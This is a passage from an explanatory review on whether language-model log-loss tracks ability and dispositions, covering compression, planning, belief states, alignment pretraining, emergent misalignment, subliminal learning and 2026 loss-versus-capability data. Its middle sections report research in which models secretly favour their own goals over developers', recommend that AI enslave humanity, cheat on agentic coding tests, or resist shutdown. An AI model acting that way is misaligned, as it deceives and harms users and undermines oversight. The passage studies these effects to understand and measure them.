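Perplexity still tracked the overall damage. In the nine cases where Singh and colleagues measured it, models with larger increases in perplexity also tended to lose more definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96. One model's perplexity jumped from 9 to 21,797, and its output was gibberish. The harm to rare words occurred mainly in models with fewer than 2 billion weights, while most models above 3 billion lost less than 15% of their definitions. The study therefore gives little reason to expect such large losses from quantization in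 frontier models.

Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, found a similar mismatch when they tested compressed versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on ten financial tasks. Ranking the compressed models by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by lost accuracy on classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, but not on questions that require calculations. GPTQ and AWQ are both methods of cutting weights to four bits, and GPTQ gave better perplexity but worse numerical answers. Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, did far more harm, lowering accuracy on numerical questions by over 40 points.

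Pruning programs use a small sample of text to decide which weights to remove. When Ye and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with the same amount of financial examples, much of the lost accuracy came back without retraining. The programs removed different weights depending on the kind of sample, so different abilities survived. These results don't contradict the correspondence for ordinary training, because compression changes the weights in ways that training never would and so can move a model off the curve that training put it on.

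### The path-finding failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the data and the network fixed and changed the form of the training target. Their task was to find the path from a center to a goal in a graph. The graph determines the answer, so a perfect predictor would have no loss. The networks trained on 200,000 graphs until they got every training answer right. On new graphs, they still chose the first step at random, because they had only learned to look up each later point from the correct previous point, which they were given during training. GPT-2, pretrained on ordinary text, also failed.

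Bachmann and Nagarajan checked that the networks relied on this shortcut by giving them a random first step. The networks nearly always followed the path from that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Once the network can predict the later points with the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the first point. Finding that point requires tracing the path back from the goal, one connection at a time. If a network had 10 possible operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and getting four steps right would usually produce no better answer than getting none right. The loss therefore provides almost no signal of partial progress during training.

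Two changes removed the problem, though the second did so only on some of the easier graphs. The first made the network write the path backward, starting from the goal. This is still next-token training, with the same network, information and minimum loss of zero, but every step is now an easy lookup. Even networks that started from random weights learned it. The second change replaced the visible part of the answer with placeholders, so the network had to work out the whole path from the graph. Where this worked, the network learned the points near the goal first and then worked backward.

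Other researchers have since found more reliable methods. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also trains the network to predict the order of upcoming tokens. On graphs with five paths of five points, this was the only method tested that reached perfect accuracy, and predicting several tokens at once failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This network solved close to 100% of the graphs in every shape tested. In the same paper's experiments, several methods that predict more than one token made next-token prediction worse. A developer who chose a training method by next-token loss alone could therefore reject one that helps with planning.

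*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimization under the next-token objective, since it persists with plenty of data. The experiment doesn't show that next-token prediction can never teach planning, since the model can learn the backward version. A large language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, and if it first wrote the path from the goal to the center, only easy lookups would remain. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories, where an author plans the backstory before writing the conflict it explains, but they did not test this.

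### Belief states

Next-token training can also lead a network to keep track of things it never sees. For example, a machine might switch between two hidden modes. It produces heads 90% of the time in mode A and 10% in mode B, and has a 10% chance of changing mode after each toss. An observer who starts with no idea of the mode and sees one head should give mode A a probability of 82% for the next toss. A second head raises this to 88%, while a tail instead lowers it to 37%. The observer's probabilities for the two modes are its belief state, which contains everything in the past tosses that helps to predict future ones.

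*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) looked for belief states in small Transformers trained only on next-token prediction. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and together the points formed a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

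A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The best prediction for the second bit is the same whether the first was 0 or 1, but the third bit depends on both. The Transformer's activations represented these two cases differently, although the relevant information was spread over several layers. So the network represented more than the next-token probabilities, unlike Liu's lookup table.

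Researchers could check these activations only because they knew the process that generated the data. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind real text, and a large model can't track all of them exactly. A linear map alone shows that the activations contain information, but not that the network uses it.

Evidence from ordinary text suggests that models don't usually settle on specific words far in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) had language models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, always choosing the most probable token, and trained linear probes to predict upcoming tokens from the activations. The probes got worse with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. A model could still have a good belief state, since that requires only probabilities for what might come next. The study also found signs of planning on particular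 tasks.

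## Experiments on how training text shapes dispositions

Changing the training text can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In the experiments below, researchers kept next-token log-loss as the training objective and changed the text. They measured dispositions, meaning how often a model gives a certain kind of answer in a test, whether or not that tendency reflects a goal.

### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

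In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most documents about AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic articles, papers and stories about an AI in a high-stakes situation, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaved well in the synthetic documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

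The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the questions from articles about AI safety and the rest from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

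| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 12 |

Given the prompt "You are an artificial intelligence", a base model predicts what an AI would do, and the added documents change which prediction has the lowest loss. Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions.

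The evidence that documents about badly behaved AI cause harm is weaker. The model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time when trained on ordinary text and 51% when trained with these documents, which is little evidence of harm because both rates are close to the 50% that guessing would give. However, a version given these documents only in the last 1% of training chose the misaligned action 74% of the time on article questions and 68% on textbook questions.

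Post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers, shrank the differences between the models but did not remove them. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout training ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. The version with late exposure still gave misaligned answers about 48% of the time. Each condition had only one training run, which took about 20,000 chip-hours, so chance may explain some of these differences.

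The content of the documents also mattered. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion helped much less than documents about the situations in the test.

#### A larger model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

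The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, with smaller differences, but not in other tests. In conversations, the models trained on the two kinds of documents mostly scored similarly to each other, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. In agentic tests, which included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens of such documents may have been too few.

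#### Would log-loss have shown the difference?

Tice and colleagues compared their models' general abilities with seven benchmarks rather than held-out log-loss. The model trained on ordinary text averaged 49%, and the one for which text about well-behaved AI was also included throughout training averaged 45%.

Log-loss on ordinary text would probably not have revealed the change in behavior. Suppose we treat the answer rates as probabilities, and a text describes an AI choosing the aligned action. The model trained on ordinary text gives that choice 55% and has a loss of 0.86 bits, while the model that gives it 91% has a loss of 0.14 bits. Such choices are probably too rare in ordinary text for this difference to show in the average loss. A test made up only of such choices would show it clearly, but the model that better matched the AI in the text would have the lower loss, so the better-behaved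 model would score worse if that AI behaved badly.

### Emergent misalignment

A much smaller amount of text can change a finished assistant. In work first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. This narrow training also changed the model's answers to questions unrelated to code. Nature Asia reports that the researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

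The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

The comparison with the original model shows that the questions alone do not produce such answers, but not whether the flaws in the examples caused the change or any fine-tuning would have done so. An experiment by Tice and colleagues offers some evidence on this, though it used different models and a different test. They trained their post-trained models further on 1.9 million harmless conversations, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned answers stayed about the same.

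They also replicated emergent misalignment without using code. The training examples paired innocent questions with subtly harmful answers about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. GPT-4o then graded the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

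All four models became broadly misaligned, whatever text about AI their pretraining included. After training on risky financial advice, even the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Although it had given good answers earlier, it was not clearly more resistant to misalignment.

#### Why narrow examples have broad effects

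A model that gave bad advice only about medicine could also have a low loss on the medical examples, so the objective alone doesn't require a broad change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find such a narrow solution, but found no strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), which summarizes another study, reports that the broadly misaligned solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

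If that is right, training tends to produce the broad solution because that solution fits the examples better. This would be consistent with the persona selection view, in which fine-tuning adjusts a character the model can already simulate. But failing to find a good narrow solution doesn't prove that none exists. The starting model also matters, since Zhang and colleagues used the network's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward.

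#### A 20% misalignment rate barely affects log-loss

The main results of these studies are rates of bad answers, and the losses that Zhang and colleagues compared are training losses, not losses on ordinary text. Even log-loss on good conversations could miss the problem. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves a model's answers unchanged 80% of the time and replaces them with harmful ones 20% of the time. Every good answer then keeps at least 80% of its old probability, so its loss rises by at most

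log₂ (1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32 bits.

For an answer of 100 tokens, the loss rises by only about 0.003 bits per token, although one in five of the model's own answers is harmful. Real fine-tuning also changes other probabilities, so the loss may rise more, but a developer could not infer from a larger rise that the model had become misaligned.

### Subliminal learning

The training text doesn't even have to mention the behavior it changes. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's preference for an animal from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

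1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of random number sequences.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in models with downloadable weights. They did not find it when the teacher and student started from different random weights.

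#### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem to explain why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, and let *d* be the small change that training then makes to the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on some unrelated input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J*d*. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

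*s* = η JᵀJ*d*

and therefore

*d* · *s* = η |J*d*|² ≥ 0

The student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If *d* was one training step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step does not raise the loss on that task. A similar argument works for log-loss measured against the teacher's full probabilities.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its output on number sequences is *a* + *b*, and its liking for cats is *a* + 2*b*. Training moves the teacher to *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, so its number output is 0.3 and its liking for cats is 0.5. The student also starts at zero and is trained only on the number output of 0.3. One step with η = 0.5 moves it to *a* = *b* = 0.15, which matches the number output and gives it a liking for cats of 0.45. In a network with a different start, the same weights may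 affect the outputs differently. If liking for cats were *a* − 2*b* there, the same step would lower it by 0.15.

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. Researchers have studied longer training in small networks that recognize handwritten digits, where the student gets better at recognizing digits even though it learns to match only some extra outputs of the teacher that have no assigned meaning. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the teacher's task throughout training and that this alignment contributed to the learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a similar result for longer training, in which part of each update still helps but the simple guarantee no longer holds.

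#### How much the shared start matters

Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning in language models is a side effect of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the original weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with all the weights in training, in base models with 160 million weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, sizes and designs. Each student had a control that trained on numbers from a model without the preference:

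| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, though sharing them makes a large difference. This contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that they are required. It is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models that share starting weights.

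Part of the signal can be how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Earlier studies of larger assistants found that shuffling the numbers mostly destroyed the effect, so those models probably relied more on their order.

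#### Log-loss on ordinary text

Tang and colleagues reported log-loss on ordinary text, using 32 held-out documents from the Pile. In the 160-million-weight models, longer training on the numbers strengthened the preference and raised this loss. But the loss rose by a similar amount in the controls, which did not acquire the preference. In the other family, with a billion weights, the loss hardly changed. Log-loss on ordinary text therefore could not have identified the students with the new preference.

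A targeted test could detect the preference, and the researchers used one: they measured the probability of the animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". If that probability rises from 1% to 36%, the loss on the name falls from 6.6 bits to 1.5. But a developer has to know which preference to look for, and the number sequences contain no obvious hint.

### Whether these dispositions are goals

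The most direct objection to all three lines of work is that a model can give an answer without having the matching goal. Tice and colleagues accept this for their own test, which they say measures propensities and not the ability to act on them. Models of that size can't carry out long tasks. They defend the test by noting that models with emergent misalignment also did worse on it. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. These checks show that the test can detect misaligned answers, but a model can recognize or predict the misaligned choice without wanting its outcome.

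Subliminal learning has a similar problem. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the teachers in studies of preferences always like the thing they pass on. A student that says "owl" may have acquired a love of owls, or the idea of an owl may come up more easily. A teacher that hated owls would help separate these explanations. Related ideas seem to spread too. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, students of wolf-loving teachers often chose "wolverine", and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a related trait sometimes increased more than the teacher's own trait.

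Some of these preferences also depend heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. When asked about its favorite animal, the trained model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in fewer than 1% under Qwen's default prompt. One would expect an agent to keep its goal when its name changed, although a network could have a goal that only some prompts activate.

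Another objection is that results from small models may not apply to large ones. This concerns mainly the work of Tice and colleagues, since emergent misalignment and subliminal learning both occurred in GPT-4o. It is also unclear how far results from fine-tuning apply to pretraining, because fine-tuning repeats one narrow kind of text, while pretraining mixes it with everything else. Tice and colleagues answer this objection better than the other studies, because documents making up only 1% of the text changed their models' answers. Still, late exposure had the largest effects on their base models, so the order of the text matters as well as its amount.

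Pursuing the same outcome by different means would be stronger evidence that a model has a goal. For example, a model whose goal is to avoid shutdown should try another way when its first attempt fails, even in tasks that don't involve questions about its preferences. OpenAI's agentic tests come closest to this, because the models had to act instead of choosing between two described actions. In those tests, the documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI made no consistent difference.

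## Log-loss and measured ability in released and frontier models

Among released base models, lower log-loss correlates closely with higher average test scores. The correlation is weaker for single tasks, and post-training can make a model much more capable without changing the base model's loss. In 2026, the losses of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but common measures of ability showed no matching change. Most of this evidence is observational. Companies' models differ in size, data and training methods at once, so comparing them can't isolate a cause the way experiments at equal loss can.

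### Correlations across public models

The belief that compression and intelligence are linked is decades old, but there was little evidence from language models until *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public base models from different developers. The researchers recorded each model's scores on up to 12 benchmarks and its log-loss in bits per character, which, like bits per byte, allows comparisons between tokenizers. They measured the loss on different text for each of the three areas the benchmarks covered: web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code for programming, and research papers for mathematics. All the text dated from June to October 2023, which made it less likely that the models had trained on it. The researchers limited each model to 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context lowers the loss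 but doesn't help with short test questions.

The overall correlation between loss and average score was −0.93, and in each area it was about −0.95. A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a downward-sloping line. At −0.93, a line accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, and scores typically differed from the line's predictions by 3.1 percentage points. Loss therefore separated strong models from weak ones well, but two models with predicted scores a point or two apart could easily rank in the opposite order.

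The models had between 1.3 billion and 72 billion weights, and larger models with more training usually have both a lower loss and better scores. This probably explains part of the correlation, so lowering the loss in some other way might not raise scores by the same amount.

The correlation also depended on the text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. The correlation between scores on MMLU's exam questions and loss was −0.89 for web pages and −0.93 for textbooks. When models solved word problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone.

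Some models did better than their loss predicted. DeepSeek's coding models scored well above the line, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included private examples resembling the tests. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models also scored well above the line in mathematics. They gave suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark questions, which suggests that they had trained on some of those questions, so the researchers left these models out of the mathematics correlation. Training on test questions can raise a test score while hardly changing the loss on research papers.

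The study covered only base models, because a post-trained model no longer predicts arbitrary text well. Huang and colleagues also cited the common belief that a model's abilities come from pretraining and stay relatively fixed afterward. That belief was reasonable in early 2024, but reasoning models soon undermined it.

### Why single tasks are harder to predict

An average over 12 benchmarks can follow a straight line even if many of the individual tasks don't. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

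Small changes to a test can also affect how scores vary with loss. As loss fell, scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. So the 39% describes one set of experiments and is not a fixed property of language models.

Lourie and colleagues also showed that the text used to measure loss can change which training data look better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of general web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture of sources. On HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better because they got the same scores at a higher loss. On a test of conversational questions, measuring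 loss on code instead of C4 reversed the ranking of the two groups.

#### The probabilities of wrong answers

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced much of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. They used five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

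1. Take the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Divide it by the total probability of the listed options.
3. Count the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability of these options.

On a set of hard science questions, the correlation between a question's score and the amount of computation used in training was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions after step 1. This was true for only 40% after step 2, and step 3 weakened the relationship further.

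The score becomes hard to predict at step 2, which brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%. A larger model gives the right answer 6%, one wrong answer 8% and the other two 1% each. The loss on the right answer falls from 5.6 bits to 4.1 bits, but its share among the options drops from 40% to 37.5%, and the larger model picks the wrong answer. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, which the loss on the right answer doesn't determine.

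These fluctuations partly cancel when scores are averaged over many questions and tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues mention earlier work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than single tasks did. This fits the strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found.

#### Predicting test scores directly

Researchers have also tried to predict large models' scores on particular tests from low-compute experiments with small models. For models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, the predictions came within 2 percentage points on four of eight tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those four tasks varied a lot between neighboring checkpoints of the same model, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

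Patel et al. (2026) note that log-loss changes smoothly with computation and extrapolates well, but that two models with almost the same loss may behave very differently on a task. Developers can avoid this problem by testing models on the task directly, but that is expensive, so Patel et al. propose forecasting task scores from other proxy metrics.

### OpenAI's loss series

Little public data of this kind existed for the strongest models until late 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, all scored on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Raschka calls this great and rare transparency from a closed lab.

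According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has fallen below 0.8 for newer models. If these figures are in nats per token, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

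Pachocki considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI because he sees pretraining as the source of AI's intelligence. According to overfeed.news, he wrote in his post that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

This is weaker evidence for loss as a measure of intelligence than it may seem. OpenAI's reasoning models also go through extensive post-training, so the base model's loss doesn't fully explain their mathematical ability. People also drew the link between 0.76 and mathematics afterward. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is at least an advance prediction, although "transformative" is too vague for a clear test.

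According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that did have a lower loss. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

#### How much faster the loss is falling

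METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. In this analysis, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, log-perplexity falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

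The exact ratio is uncertain because only a few models came out after the break. METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The old rate averages over periods in which the loss fell at very different speeds. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only about 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. Compared with those two years, the recent decline looks steeper than METR's ratio suggests.

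Ordinary scaling would not produce such a break. In the scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, each reduction in loss requires a larger increase in model size and data than the one before. If a developer increases both at a steady percentage rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly. A faster fall therefore needs another cause, such as a sudden increase in computation, better training methods, or training data that resemble the test text more closely.

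### Reinforcement learning and the loss

Anthropic published its own series on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, which developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, his main empirical point is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss.

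One of Kaplan's measures of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists the following figures and labels the scores AECI, apparently Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
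| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in log-perplexity but by 22 points in ability as measured by ECI. The best ECI score rises by about 16.6 points per year, so 22 points is about 16 months of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

A rough comparison with GPT-4.5 suggests that loss could explain little of o3's gain over GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's log-perplexity is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If the lower loss caused all 10 points, a reduction of 0.002 would account for about 0.7 points at the same rate, leaving more than 21 of o3's 22 points unexplained. A ranking by loss would also put GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

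Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, oaoage reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

#### What the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 can show

The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 doesn't contradict the experiments in which base models with equal loss and the same training data had equal abilities. The two models may have been about equally capable before post-training, and we would expect their losses to be nearly identical if they started from the same or closely related base models. But people use the post-trained models, and a base model's loss does not show how capable those are.

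Besides being trained with reinforcement learning, o3 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it can use far more computation on a question than GPT-4o does. A base model's loss does not capture this extra computation either, because it measures one prediction at a time on existing text. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

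A defender of Pachocki's view could answer that the base model already had the abilities and reinforcement learning only made them usable, so loss measures a model's potential. This may be right, but it makes loss much less useful as a measure of what a system can do now. Two products with the same base model scored 127 and 149, and the loss doesn't indicate how much higher a better method could raise the score.

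The timing of industry progress also fits Kaplan's point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, reasoning models appeared and the leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that several changes came within the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, so timing alone can't show how much each contributed. It also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings, which could explain the difference.

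### Ability at a fixed loss in open-weight models

Pairs such as GPT-4o and o3 are striking, but they may not be typical. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly ability rises at a given loss across many models. The study used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

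ECI score = a − b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

where the fit determines a, b and c. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.90). That figure describes loss and date together, so it doesn't mean that loss alone predicts ability this well.

The estimate of c was 6.9 points per year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two base models have the same log-perplexity but the finished models come out a year apart, the later one should score about 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points per year over the same period, so ability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

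Roughly half of the progress in these models thus went along with lower loss. The other half went along with the date in the formula, which stands for everything else that improved over time, not only post-training. Better training text, for example, can raise ability at the same loss. In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, models trained on educational web pages did better on exam questions than other models with the same loss.

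The step from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points in about 11 months, more than three times Ivanov's average rate. A likely reason is that all 19 of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump from ordinary assistants to reasoning models. The sample is also small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to leading companies' closed models. Limiting the analysis to one developer's models could change the estimate substantially, though the full-sample estimate stayed within the error bars of these narrower analyses.

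#### What a limit on loss assumes

These estimates matter for Pachocki's proposal, which Kaplan describes as having companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. To the extent that such a limit relies on loss, it depends on a given loss meaning about the same level of ability regardless of which company trained the model or when. On Ivanov's numbers, a fixed limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, because ability would keep rising even if loss stayed within the limit.

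The proposal also assumes that companies can't easily change their loss without changing their models' abilities. oaoage reports Kaplan's objection that the loss depends on how a company arranges training and formats the test. Kaplan also objects that a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

### Disputes over the 2026 acceleration

People who accept OpenAI's figures still disagree about what the sudden fall in loss means. It could come partly from how OpenAI measured loss, or it could be a real improvement that will not last. If the improvement is both real and important, we would expect to see it in tests of ability.

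#### Tokenizers and code

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small. Even a few thousand tokens can reveal small differences in loss between models on this particular code, so the sample size matters more for whether the code represents anything broader. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between loss on web pages and test scores kept strengthening until the sample reached about 3 million characters.

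The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could make the decline in loss before February 2026 look too slow, though it can't by itself explain a break at that date. If the newer tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per token would correspond to 0.859 per GPT-4 token. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, and the acceleration in 2026 would be smaller.

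A further objection is that newer models train on a larger share of code, which should lower their loss on code even if they get no better at anything else. The experiments with C4 and RedPajama show that this is a realistic problem, because one group of models looked better or worse depending on whether loss was measured on code or web text.

Ivanov measured log-perplexity on three mixtures of text newer than the models' training data, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous sources. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the estimate of 52% hardly depended on which one he used. So among open-weight models, loss on code is a reasonable stand-in for loss in general. But each mixture combined three datasets, and individual datasets did not always agree as closely. OpenAI's figures come from one company's codebase, and only OpenAI can check whether its models improved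 as quickly on other text.

#### A backlog of ordinary improvements

The acceleration could also be real but temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that most of it fits what was already known about OpenAI. The company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply those two years of improvements together and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

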